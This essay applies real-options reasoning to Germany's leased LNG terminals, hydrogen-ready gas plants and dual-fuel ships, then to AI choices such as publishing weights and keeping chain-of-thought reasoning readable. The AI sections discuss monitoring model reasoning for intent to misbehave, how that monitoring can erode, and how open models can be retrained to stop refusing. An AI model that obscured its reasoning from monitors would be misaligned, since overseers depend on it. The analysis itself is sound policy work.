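All these estimates depend on assumptions about how prices behave. Mehrara and colleagues use a volatility of 42 percent for the European carbon price in two scenarios, based on prices from 2020 to 2024, and 52 percent in the third, based on 2012 to 2024. In Pindyck's formula, with interest and payout rates of 4 percent, a project whose value moves in step with the carbon price would have to be worth about 4 times its cost to justify investing at the lower volatility, and 5.2 times at the higher one. The choice of years can therefore change the investment threshold by almost a third. Synthetic fuel has no price history, so Mehrara and colleagues use figures for petrol and biodiesel. A random walk also poorly describes a carbon price that a government can change overnight by issuing more permits.

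Models also have to specify when the decision maker learns something. In the Texas example, four uncertainties are resolved in 2040, just in time for the second round of building. Webster calls the timing of information and decisions a critical assumption. In the Rotterdam example, the demonstrators always produce their results before the final design. If they sometimes finished too late for the company to change technology, the right to switch would be worth less. At a 5 percent discount rate, it would still cover its €60 million cost if the results had a 36 percent chance of arriving in time, provided that the alternative was a park with only sodium-sulphur batteries.

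The models also have a single owner or planner who pays for flexibility and receives the benefit. Webster's planner can hold back on building gas plants in 2030 because nobody else will build them. In a competitive market, a company that held back might lose its customers to a rival that didn't. Thijssen and colleagues also point out that delaying carbon capture may be best for a firm even if society would prefer it to start sooner.

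Finally, in both models, switching works whenever the owner wants it to. The energy park's suppliers are still in business when the company chooses its storage, and they deliver whatever size it orders. The cement company's equipment captures all of its carbon dioxide, and the company can always find someone to transport and store it.

Together, these problems can make the right to switch not worth buying, even if each seems manageable. Suppose the Rotterdam company has a 50 percent chance of getting its test results in time and, separately, a 70 percent chance that its preferred supplier can deliver. The right to switch would be worth €83 million with only the first problem and €116 million with only the second, so it would be worth buying in either case. With both problems, it would be worth €58 million, which is less than it costs.

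## Do real energy fallbacks stay cheap and reversible?

In the previous section's models, an owner can switch whenever it is profitable. Germany's real fallbacks are a harder test of reversibility. Since 2022, German governments have leased floating terminals to import gas by sea and planned gas power plants that can later change to hydrogen. Shipping companies buy similar flexibility when they order vessels that can run on a second fuel.

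### Gas terminals on a lease

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to minus 162 degrees Celsius so that tankers can carry it. The importing country needs a terminal to turn the liquid back into gas, and Germany had none when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A permanent terminal on land takes years to build, but a floating terminal is a ship that a country can lease and moor at a jetty. Germany had its first floating terminal running by December 2022.

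*At all costs. Germany shifts to LNG*, an early 2023 analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes how the German government leased five ships for 5, 10 or 15 years. Depending on the contract, the government could return a ship early, use it as an ordinary tanker or lease it to someone else. Parliament approved €9.8 billion for the leases, quay work, maintenance and insurance up to 2038. The forecast soon rose to about €10.5 billion.

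These are gross costs, and the terminals also earn money from companies that book slots to unload gas. State-owned Deutsche Energy Terminal (DET) runs four of the sites. LNG Industry's *Commission approves €4.06 billion German State aid measure to support floating LNG* reports that these four are expected to lose €4.06 billion between 2023 and 2033, or €4.96 billion if things go badly. A loss was expected from the outset because Germany had signed the leases at the peak of the crisis, when ships were expensive.

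The expected loss is about €1 billion per terminal. Reuters' *How Germany is building up LNG import terminals* (2025) gives roughly the same figure for building a permanent terminal at Stade, on the Elbe near Hamburg. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, since a terminal on land also has running costs and income, but they give an idea of the premium Germany is paying to get import capacity several years sooner, with the option to give it up if the country needs less gas.

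### Did the way out work?

Germany soon had more ships than it could use.

| Site | Start of service | What happened to the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelmshaven 1 | December 2022 | Still in use |
| Brunsbüttel | February 2023 | Still in use |
| Wilhelmshaven 2 | August 2025, after a planned start in 2023 | Still in use |
| Stade | November 2026, after a planned start in late 2023 | Spent part of the delay in Jordan |
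| Mukran | 2024 | In Egypt since 2025 |

At Mukran, on the Baltic island of Rügen, the government had sublet its ship to a private operator, Deutsche ReGas. In February 2025 Deutsche ReGas ended the contract, leaving the government with a ship on a 15-year lease. Argus Media's *Germany's Deutsche Regas terminates LNG FSRU charter* (2025) reports that the company had failed to sell its unloading slots for the first quarter and blamed "ruinous" pricing by DET. DET had sold all 50 of the slots it offered, possibly because it set no minimum price in December.

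The Stade ship had never started work. DET and the site's developer cancelled their contracts with each other after disputes over schedules and payments, leaving the ship idle. NewsBase's *Germany seeks to sub-charter floating LNG terminals amid contract disputes* reports that when journalists asked about the surplus in March 2025, an economy ministry official replied that it was "never set in stone" that Germany would use the ships for ten years.

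Both ships had new users within months. Pindyck's steelmaker could sell its plant only to buyers who faced the same poor market, but a ship can move to a country with a different market. Egypt and Jordan wanted import capacity when Germany had too much. In this respect, the floating terminals were more reversible than terminals built on land.

The two subleases left Germany with different options, though. DET told Riviera that it had arranged the Jordanian contract so as not to interfere with completing Stade (*Energos Force reassigned as Germany weighs next steps for Stade LNG terminal*). Offshore Energy later reported that the contract guaranteed the ship's return in time, and the ship came back in September 2026. The Mukran ship went to a state energy company in Egypt on a long-term contract. LNG Industry's *Deutsche ReGas restores full capacity* (2026) reports that Deutsche ReGas signed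 a charter in October 2026 for another floating terminal at Mukran, which should arrive in the winter of 2027/28. By then, Mukran will have gone almost three years without a second ship, including two winters when gas supplies were tight.

A sublease with a right of recall preserves the option and recovers some of its cost. A long sublease without that right is close to selling the option, and the owner should charge accordingly. It's hard to say whether Germany did so. The Bundesrechnungshof's *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 09 (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie)* (2025), a report from the federal audit office to parliament's budget committee, states that the auditors did not know the terms of the Egyptian contract.

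The auditors had a similar complaint about the terminals as a whole. The government earned €275.6 million from the ships in 2024, less than the €325 million it had budgeted. For 2026 it proposed to spend €575 million on DET, the ships and their sites, but it put the income in the same budget line and did not show spending and income separately. Members of parliament therefore could not see how large a premium they were voting on.

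### Too many terminals, or enough for a bad winter?

Critics argued from the start that Germany was buying far too much capacity. The plans OSW described would have raised capacity to 54 billion cubic metres a year by 2027, counting private and onshore terminals. The government estimated that terminals had to fill a gap of 33.9 billion cubic metres in 2023, falling to 19.7 billion by 2030. Those estimates already included a 10 percent safety margin and some demand from neighbouring countries. The German Institute for Economic Research concluded in 2023 that the floating terminals would be enough without the onshore ones.

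Actual imports have been lower than either estimate. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group that campaigns against the terminals, counts 106 terawatt-hours of LNG in 2025, or about 10 billion cubic metres. DET's three working terminals supplied 79 terawatt-hours of this and ran at about 65 percent of capacity, according to Energy Market Price (2026). That rate may overstate demand for the terminals if DET filled its slots by selling them below cost.

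However, a low rate of use is weak evidence against a fallback. The convertible plant in the earlier examples was worth a premium even though the company had an 80 percent chance of never converting it. The terminals' value depends on what a shortage would have cost and how much they reduced its likelihood. If a winter without enough gas would have cost the German economy €100 billion, the four terminals together had to cut the chance of such a winter by just over four percentage points to justify a loss of €4.06 billion. A reduction of that size was easy to believe in the autumn of 2022, and the audit office also accepts that the emergency justified the leases.

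Each additional terminal needs its own calculation, and the critics have a stronger case against these. If a fifth terminal also loses €1 billion but cuts the chance of a shortage by only half a percentage point, its protection is worth €500 million. A government in a panic will tend to treat all five as one decision. But the German government didn't know in 2022 which sites would be finished on time, and two were years late, so ordering some spares was sensible.

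The autumn of 2026 has tested the security argument. The war in Iran pushed up gas prices over the summer, and importers put off filling their storage. Reuters' *Germany to Set Up State Gas Reserve After Missing Winter Storage Targets* (2026) puts German storage at 62 percent at the end of October, against a target of 70 percent. The government said supplies were secure because Germany can now import gas through its LNG terminals and by pipeline from Norway.

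This reply is plausible on volume. The missing eight percentage points of storage amount to roughly 19 terawatt-hours. *LNG Infrastructure Delivers*, an article from the gas industry association Die Gas- und Wasserstoffwirtschaft, reports that DET's terminals delivered a record of more than 25 terawatt-hours in the first quarter of 2026. The ship at Stade started operating on 16 November and should add as much as 3.2 billion cubic metres in 2027.

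But a terminal holds very little gas. Germany leased the ships to protect itself against losing a pipeline, and in 2026 the problem is in the LNG market. Wehrmann and Wettengel (2026), in *Germany orders state-owned gas importer to increase storage filling*, quote the energy researcher Anne-Sophie Corbeau, who advised European countries to have coal plants and a rationing plan for industry ready because LNG was short worldwide. According to Deutsche Umwelthilfe, 96 percent of Germany's LNG in 2025 came from the United States, far from the Persian Gulf. Cargoes can therefore keep arriving, but German buyers have to outbid other buyers for them.

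A fallback can also weaken other precautions. Schöneberg (2026) notes in *Neues LNG-Terminal in Stade* that the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, often cites the terminals as the reason low storage is no danger even in a cold winter. If a country stores less gas because it has terminals, the terminals add less security than their capacity suggests. The government seems to have partly accepted this. It ordered the state-owned importer to store another 8 terawatt-hours by mid-December, and it is setting up a reserve of 24 terawatt-hours against severe disruptions such as sabotage. The reserve will cost between €1.26 billion and €1.81 billion plus running costs and hold about as much gas as DET's terminals delivered in their best quarter.

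### When the temporary terminal makes way for a permanent one

The government presented the floating terminals as a stopgap. To get approval for the state aid, it promised the European Commission that it would stop using the ships at Brunsbüttel and Stade once permanent terminals open there, and then sublet them until the leases expire.

This rule makes clear when to give up the floating terminals, and it protects private investors from a subsidised competitor. But it reduces flexibility, because Germany must give up the arrangement it can exit while staying committed to the permanent terminals. The permanent terminal at Stade will be much larger than the ship, and its permit lets it handle fossil gas until the end of 2043, according to Radio Hamburg's *Erstes Gas soll in Stader LNG-Terminal fließen*. As of September 2025, the developer planned to open it in 2027. If it does, the ship, which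 arrived three years late, will operate for only about a year before its replacement opens.

The permanent terminals also have a fallback, since their developers intend to import ammonia later and make hydrogen from it. Reuters describes the Stade terminal as "ammonia-ready", but OSW doubts such labels. Ammonia and liquid hydrogen have different chemical properties from LNG, so an owner would have to rebuild much of the terminal at considerable expense, though it would be cheaper if the designers allowed for it at the start. "Ready" can mean anything from a tank built of suitable steel to an empty plot beside the jetty, so a buyer who pays extra for readiness should ask for a list of the parts that would need replacing and a price for each.

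Deutsche Umwelthilfe called for a moratorium on LNG when the Stade ship began operating. The case for a moratorium is stronger for the permanent terminals than for the ships. If Germany turns out to need less gas in the 2030s, it can sublet a ship again. An investor who has put €1 billion into tanks and pipes on the Elbe will want to use them for as long as the permit allows, because most of that money can't be recovered.

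### Power plants that may one day burn hydrogen

Germany has decided to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038 at the latest. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) estimates that this will remove more than 30 gigawatts of capacity that can run whatever the weather. Wind and solar power can't replace it on a still winter evening, so the government has chosen a real version of the convertible plant, with hydrogen as the second fuel.

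On 15 January 2026, the economy ministry announced an agreement in principle with the European Commission. The government would hold tenders in 2026 for 12 gigawatts of new capacity, to be running by 2031. Ten gigawatts must be able to generate for long periods, which in practice favours gas plants, and the other two are open to batteries and other technologies. Modern Power Systems reports that every new gas plant in the tenders must be hydrogen-ready and must stop emitting carbon dioxide by 2045, although owners may be able to use carbon capture instead of hydrogen. Two gigawatts are to switch to hydrogen by 2040 and another two by 2043, with subsidies for the difference in fuel cost. In March 2026, parliament still had to pass the law and the Commission had to give its final approval.

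The tenders won't show what convertibility costs, because every gas plant must have it and no bidder will quote a price for a plant without it. But we can calculate how much it has to save to be worth paying for. Suppose a plant opens in 2031 and has a 50 percent chance of converting in 2045. At a discount rate of 5 percent, each euro spent on readiness at the start has to save about four euros if the plant converts. If conversion were due in the eighth year, it would have to save only about three, so a later deadline weakens the case for paying for readiness at the start.

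The deadline has moved. Under the previous government's 2024 draft law, new hydrogen-ready plants would have had to switch to hydrogen by their eighth year. That government collapsed before parliament could vote. The Bundesrechnungshof noted in September 2025 that the new government wanted up to 20 gigawatts of gas plants and had so far set no hydrogen requirement, on the grounds that it needed the plants quickly. The 2045 deadline followed four months later. A plant that opens in 2031 would have had to switch by about 2039 under the old draft, but most such plants can now burn gas for six years longer.

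The date for using this option changed twice in less than two years, before anyone had built a plant under either plan. Several more governments could change a deadline that is 19 years away. The reason for the change will probably come up again, because a government worried about blackouts in 2044 will find it hard to close gas plants that haven't converted.

### Does the fallback lock in gas?

Environmental groups say the "hydrogen-ready" label is mostly a way to make new gas plants acceptable. A hydrogen-ready design could encourage investment in gas, much as the option to add carbon capture can encourage investment in coal.

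Whether it does depends on what Germany would build otherwise. If the alternative is a gas plant that can't convert, or a coal plant that stays open longer, the convertible plant is an improvement even if it never burns hydrogen. If the alternative is batteries, the subsidy may create the lock-in. Deutsche Umwelthilfe commissioned a legal opinion arguing that the plan could break European state aid rules because the government should have considered large batteries too. The energy company 1KOMMA5° has complained to the Commission that the subsidies distort competition.

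Batteries compete well with gas plants at covering a few hours in the evening. They're much less suited to a week without wind, because their owner has to pay for a week's worth of storage that may be needed only once or twice a year. The critics' argument is therefore convincing for only part of the 10 gigawatts. Nobody knows exactly how large that part is, which is a reason to hold the tenders in stages, as the government intends to do with further rounds in 2027 and 2029/30. It can then take account of what batteries cost at the time of each round.

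It also matters how often the plants run. Ten gigawatts of gas plants that run for 500 hours a year produce 5 terawatt-hours of electricity and serve as a backup. At 4,000 hours, they produce 40 terawatt-hours and burn eight times as much gas, which gives Germany a gas-based power system. Taylor Wessing reports a heated debate over a proposal to run reserve plants to hold down electricity prices. The proposal would increase the plants' running hours and take away income that battery owners were counting on, so it deserves at least as much attention from critics as the hydrogen label does.

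### Where would the hydrogen come from?

Expensive fuel matters less in a plant that rarely runs. Suppose electricity from hydrogen costs €150 per megawatt-hour more than electricity from gas. A 500-megawatt plant would then cost an extra €37.5 million a year if it ran for 500 hours, and €300 million if it ran for 4,000. The subsidy for the early conversions is therefore affordable if the plants run only as backup.

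But rare use makes the supply of hydrogen harder to organise, because somebody has to pay for pipelines and storage that stand idle most of the time. Among the German projects Reuters lists, the utility Uniper plans to build a 200-megawatt electrolyser in Wilhelmshaven, which would make hydrogen from water and electricity. If the electrolyser turns 70 percent of its electricity into hydrogen and the power plants turn 55 percent of the hydrogen back into electricity, the first two gigawatts of converted plants would use as much hydrogen in an hour as the electrolyser makes in 26. To run for 500 hours a year, they would need one and a half such electrolysers working without a break.

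That is not an impossible amount, and OSW cites estimates that Germany will import about two-thirds of its hydrogen anyway. But producers want customers before they build, and the agreement doesn't require any plant to switch before 2040. Until then, the power plants will do little to create the hydrogen supply they need to convert. The company that burned gas for 15 years and learned nothing about hydrogen had the same problem. The 2024 draft partly addressed this by also calling for 500 megawatts of plants that would burn only hydrogen from the start. These plants would have been expensive, but they would have shown what the fuel and turbines cost in practice and given a supplier a customer.

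### Ships that can change fuel

Shipowners can buy two levels of the same kind of flexibility. A dual-fuel ship has the engine and tanks to burn either fuel oil or another fuel, such as methanol, from its first voyage. A "methanol-ready" ship burns only fuel oil but is designed with room for the tanks and pipes that methanol would require.

When the Danish shipping company Maersk ordered eight large container ships in 2021 that could burn methanol as well as oil, it put the extra cost at 10 to 15 percent of the price, or between $17 million and $26 million for a ship of about $175 million. The owner can then switch fuels in either direction before each voyage at almost no cost, and no law or contract has to force the switch. However, the option has value only if ports sell low-carbon methanol at a price that the owner or its customers will pay.

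The tanks also take up space. Methanol holds less energy than fuel oil, so a ship needs about 2.4 times the volume to travel the same distance. An owner who converts a ship that wasn't designed for the larger tanks may have to give up cargo space or refuel more often. The conversion also takes the ship out of service. When Maersk converted the container ship *Maersk Halifax* in 2024, the work took almost three months. If such a ship earns $50,000 a day, the owner loses about $4.5 million in earnings, on top of the shipyard's bill.

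A ready design makes sense if it cuts these later costs by enough. Suppose it saves $10 million on a conversion in ten years, and the owner thinks there is a 30 percent chance of converting. At a 5 percent discount rate, the owner should pay up to about $1.8 million for it. If the chance is 10 percent, the limit falls to about $600,000. A cheap measure, such as leaving space for a tank and strengthening the deck beneath it, may pass this test, but buying the tank early usually will not.

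The value of being able to convert a ship also depends on its age. If a ship lasts 25 years, an owner who converts it in its tenth year has 15 years to recover the cost. By the twentieth year only five remain, and the owner will probably prefer to scrap the ship and order a new one. Readiness to convert is therefore worth little by the middle of a ship's life, even if the ship is in perfect condition. The same is true of a gas plant that opens in 2031 and has to convert in 2045.

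### Who decides to switch?

Owners sometimes fail to use an option even when it would be profitable. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies tend to apply options reasoning to projects they will find hard to abandon. Unlike a financial option, a project has no fixed expiry date or visible price. If it disappoints in its original market, its managers can look for another market or change the technology, and it is very difficult to prove that nothing will ever work. So the company keeps funding a project it justified starting on the grounds that it could stop cheaply.

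Both German fallbacks fit this description. In 2022 the LNG terminals were an emergency replacement for Russian gas. By 2023, officials were also promoting them as a way to supply landlocked neighbours such as Czechia and as future gateways for hydrogen. In 2026 they became the reason not to worry about storage. The gas plants, likewise, may be converted to hydrogen, fitted with carbon capture, kept on standby for windless weeks or used to hold down prices. Some of these uses are good. But every added use is another reason to keep the plant or terminal, so its owner will never have to admit that the original plan has failed.

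Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set the conditions for abandoning a project before starting it. A company that stops on schedule will sometimes stop just before it would have discovered a better use for the project. That risk may be too great for a research project, but it seems worth taking for a power plant whose purpose is known.

The owner also needs a reason to convert the plant when the deadline arrives. Suppose converting costs €60 million more than continuing to burn gas. With only a deadline, the owner would have a reason to lobby for an extension, which would save €60 million. If the government had withheld €80 million of the plant's subsidy until conversion, the owner would instead gain €20 million by converting. The government could still grant an extension, but the owner would no longer gain by asking for one. This deposit works only if hydrogen is available, so the contract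 would also have to specify who pays if the pipeline is late.

It helps if whoever decides whether to change course has no stake in the original plan. DET's mandate is to run LNG terminals, so it is poorly placed to judge when Germany has too many. Germany used its exit option in 2025 because budget rules required the ministry and DET to limit losses, which put pressure on them to sublet the idle ships, and because the audit office demanded that they correct mistakes.

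### The cost of keeping a fallback ready

A fallback usually keeps costing money after it is built. The floating terminal at Brunsbüttel went out of service for about two months of upgrades in September 2025, and DET timed the work so that the ship would be back for the winter. Gas plants that run for a few hundred hours a year need staff and maintenance all year. Germany has paid power plants only for the electricity they sell, so a plant on standby earns nothing. From 2032 the government also wants to pay owners for keeping plants available. It would fund this through a levy, in effect an annual fee that electricity customers pay to keep the option open, but it has yet to settle the details.

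Such fees can offset much of a fallback's value. In the three-plant example, with a 20 percent chance of expensive gas and the extra cost due in ten years, the company could pay a premium of up to 3.7 million. If keeping the convertible plant ready costs another 0.2 million a year for inspections, training and a supply contract for the second fuel, those costs have a present value of about 1.5 million over ten years. That lowers the maximum premium to about 2.2 million.

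If the company skips the upkeep, the fallback may stop working while still appearing in its plans. Suppose there is then a 10 percent chance each year that the fuel supplier closes or the last engineers who know the system leave. After ten years, the chance that the company can still convert is only 35 percent, and the most it should pay for convertibility drops from 3.7 million to 1.3 million. Upkeep is worth its cost here, because the company can pay a premium of up to 2.2 million if it maintains the fallback. If upkeep cost 0.4 million a year, that limit would drop to about 0.6 million, and the company should instead skip the upkeep and pay no more than 1.3 million for convertibility.

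## Which AI development choices are hard to reverse?

Germany sent two of its floating gas terminals abroad when it had more than it needed, but a company cannot take back an AI model after publishing it. The model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and anyone who downloads them can keep, copy and change them.

Publishing a model's weights is technically irreversible, because no amount of money or agreement would retrieve every copy. Most other choices are easier to undo, but some become economically irreversible because a business has organised itself around them and changing course would cost too much. Others become politically irreversible because the people who would have to agree to a change refuse.

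### Publishing the weights or controlling access

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers. Customers send requests through a website, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The company can screen requests, close accounts or switch the model off. With open weights, anyone can run the model privately and retrain it, even so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

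Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists ways to trace a modified copy to the published model it came from, and to mark weights so that copies stay recognisable. These methods may help an investigator identify a copy, but whoever has it can keep using it.

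By contrast, a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department later lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have removed the copies people already had.

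Developers can also publish a model's weights in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full version with 1.5 billion weights in November. Between releases, it looked for problems. Each release was permanent, so the delay preserved only the choice of whether to publish the larger versions.

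Staged release now usually starts with access that the developer can take back. Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes some of its models, describes one such sequence in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It begins with API access for a limited group, widens to monitored public access and may end with open weights. In an additional stage, customers can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can revoke access at any time before it publishes the weights.

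Offering hosted access to a model is often better than locking it away, because the developer learns more about how people would misuse it and can still withdraw access. Hosted access is a trial like the pilot project in an earlier section, but it costs less to abandon. The trial is imperfect because people may behave differently once the provider's filters and monitoring are gone.

Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. For riskier ones, approved researchers could either download the weights or work in a closed environment without receiving a copy. Researchers who download the weights could leak them, even by accident, so the developer can reliably end access only with the closed environment.

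Neither proposal specifies what evidence should move a model to the next stage. Thinking Machines' decision to publish its Inkling models suggests how a developer might decide. The company ran its own safety tests, had four outside organisations test the models, and trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests. Those versions were no more useful for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks than open models already available, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

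That is a reasonable test for a single release, but it can mislead when applied to many. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the existing risk by 5 percent, the total rises by 63 percent, although no single release looks important. A developer should therefore also compare its model with what was available a few years ago.

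### Who pays for keeping a model closed?

The developer bears part of the premium by running the servers, vetting users and monitoring what they do. Users bear part of it too, because they face higher prices and have to send their data to someone else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60 percent of the price. The price difference reflects the better model and the company's profit as well as the cost of control.

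AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that closed models would leave businesses and public agencies dependent on a handful of firms. With open weights, these users can inspect a model before relying on it, adapt it to their work and keep their data private. A closed model preserves the developer's options by limiting those of its users. The June shutdown supports this argument, because nobody could have switched off a model that customers were running on their own machines.

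The commentary proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is confident evidence of unacceptable risk. This standard works well for harms that appear gradually, but badly for a dangerous capability that researchers discover after the model is published, because AI Frontiers acknowledges that withdrawing the model may then be impossible.

Under Bernanke's bad-news principle, a developer considering a six-month delay should compare the harm it might avoid by learning of a danger in time with six months of lost benefits, not with the whole value of open AI.

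But a temporary restriction can become permanent. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too capable to open safely in any form, which would leave most of the world without them. A government that has restricted access may also find reasons to keep doing so, which would make the restriction politically hard for users to reverse.

### What can one firm's restraint achieve?

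A developer that withholds its weights can keep a capability out of circulation only if nobody else publishes a similar model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four major open releases between February and August 2026: GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that gap persists, withholding a leading model delays open access to similar capabilities by months rather than years.

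The last of these releases, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, caused a public dispute. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic described the model as a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude closed did not prevent the release.

Suppose publishing a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected loss of $200 million. If a rival is 75 percent likely to publish an equally dangerous model soon, withholding the first model avoids an expected loss of only about $50 million, plus whatever the delay is worth.

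The value of the delay depends on who uses it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or find a substitute, from opportunists, who mostly use what is freely available. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders without special access take 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, 61 percent of those attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute. Withholding can therefore give sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders while still stopping many opportunists.

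A developer could instead give selected defenders early access and publish later. The probability that a defender is ready before an attacker finds a substitute and before the public release is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy their protection, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, six months gives defenders a 60 percent chance, and an unlimited period raises it only to 72 percent. If attackers need four months on average, about the time it takes open models to catch up, λ is 3 and the chance with an unlimited period drops to 45 percent. Speeding up defenders can therefore help more than lengthening the period.

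Commey's model uses illustrative inputs rather than measured ones. Controlled access was the best policy in 8 percent of cases when the inputs varied over narrow ranges, and in 32 percent when they varied over wide ones. The model can help identify what a developer should measure, but it can't settle whether to publish.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers check this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and consider how their decisions affect its readability. The 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

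Their argument depends on how current models work. Most are transformers, which process text through a series of layers and pass information only from earlier layers to later ones. To continue a long calculation, the model has to write something down and read it again, so difficult reasoning leaves at least some trace in the text. Researchers are developing designs that can repeat the calculation internally, on lists of numbers. Such a model might never need to put its reasoning into words.

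Models' written reasoning is incomplete even now, and a harmless-looking chain of thought doesn't prove that a model is safe. But it can provide an early warning, and a fallback is worth more if its owner learns in time that it's needed. Readable reasoning is therefore mainly a way to find out when to use a fallback, such as withdrawing a model.

How hard it is to restore readable reasoning depends on how the developer lost it. If the text became less clear during training, the developer can return to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved earlier. This wastes some training but is technically simple. If the developer has adopted a design that reasons internally, it may have to train a different model. By then, customers may depend on the existing model's speed or abilities, and engineers may have built their tools around it, which would make the choice economically hard to reverse.

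Some measurements suggest that keeping the reasoning of today's models readable requires fairly small sacrifices. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to test how well a second AI system could predict properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, and could come close to it in capability, but used more computing power. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax". However, OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once and mainly tested mathematics, science and coding.

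In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how shortening a model's reasoning to save money affects its completeness and clarity. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to use fewer words, then had another AI system score its reasoning for these qualities from 0 to 4. The average score on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training recovered 56 percent of the loss while keeping 80 percent of the savings.

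If the shorter reasoning saved a developer $10 million a year, recovering just over half of the lost readability would take back about $2 million of those annual savings, in addition to the cost of the extra training. The tradeoff was worse on competition mathematics, where further training recovered only 24 percent of the lost readability and kept 73 percent of the savings. A developer that wanted full readability would do better to keep the original model.

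The evidence on how ordinary training affects the readability of a model's reasoning is mixed. OpenAI found no material decline in two large training runs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that readability can improve during training, but that letting a model reason longer may reduce this gain even as performance rises. It also found lower readability on harder tasks, where a warning may matter most. Developers therefore need to keep measuring readability.

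None of these experiments measures how much capability or speed a developer would give up by rejecting a design that reasons internally. That loss could be small today and large if researchers improve such designs. The experiments found that keeping current models readable takes little sacrifice, which is a good reason to do it but a weak basis for predicting whether companies will still do so when the alternative performs much better.

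The developer pays to keep a model's reasoning readable, while much of the benefit goes to people a dangerous model might harm. Outsiders often can't check whether the developer is doing so. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows customers summaries of a model's reasoning rather than the original, and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. But Korbak and colleagues warn that publishing the full reasoning could push companies to train it to look harmless, which would make it less informative.

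Publishing test results partly addresses this problem. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct training pressure on its models' reasoning. The company also promises to report monitorability results for future leading models, but only for as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, which leaves it free to stop. A binding commitment would be stronger, but Korbak and colleagues point out that it could also block training that makes models safer while making their reasoning slightly less readable.

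### Replaceable suppliers and human skills

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in the June shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company had to disable the affected models abruptly. Its other models kept working, so customers whose software could run on one of them had a fallback. Those that needed Fable 5's abilities had to wait at least 19 days.

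Suppose a company loses $200,000 a day when its AI system is unavailable. A 19-day shutdown costs it $3.8 million. If such a shutdown has a 10 percent chance each year, a perfect substitute is worth up to $380,000 a year. A substitute that can do only 70 percent of the work is worth up to $266,000. The company has to use part of that amount to pay for tests and maintenance, which are necessary because instructions and checks written for one model may not work with another.

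A second supplier also helps less if the same event can stop both. Another American company could receive the same kind of order as Anthropic. The permanence of open weights is an advantage here, because an open model that the customer has already downloaded would keep running, although it would probably be less capable.

Both the probability and the daily loss in this example are guesses. The June shutdown proves that access can end without notice, but one event isn't enough to estimate how often that will happen, and the public statements about it don't include a total for customers' losses.

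Human skills can be a fallback when no substitute system is available, but they need practice. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28 to 22 percent. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. The result is still a reason for hospitals to test how well their doctors perform without AI.

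Regular practice without AI may preserve employees' skills with fairly little loss of output. If AI doubles what an employee can do in a day, an employee who works without it one day in ten produces 5 percent less than one who always uses it. This may be too little practice for a difficult skill, and it does not help new recruits who never learned to do the work unaided. They would need full training, which could take years if the experienced staff have already left.

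The number of skilled people also matters. If an organisation used to need 100 people for a task and has kept ten who can do it by hand, it can handle only about a tenth of the work in an emergency. It should decide in advance which work to prioritise.

The employer pays for practice and backup suppliers every year, but the benefit may come long after the current managers have left. A profitable company can therefore let its fallback lapse even if keeping it would be worthwhile. The company can usually rebuild it later, so the lock-in is economic, but rebuilding may take longer than the crisis lasts.

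### Systems that advise and systems that act

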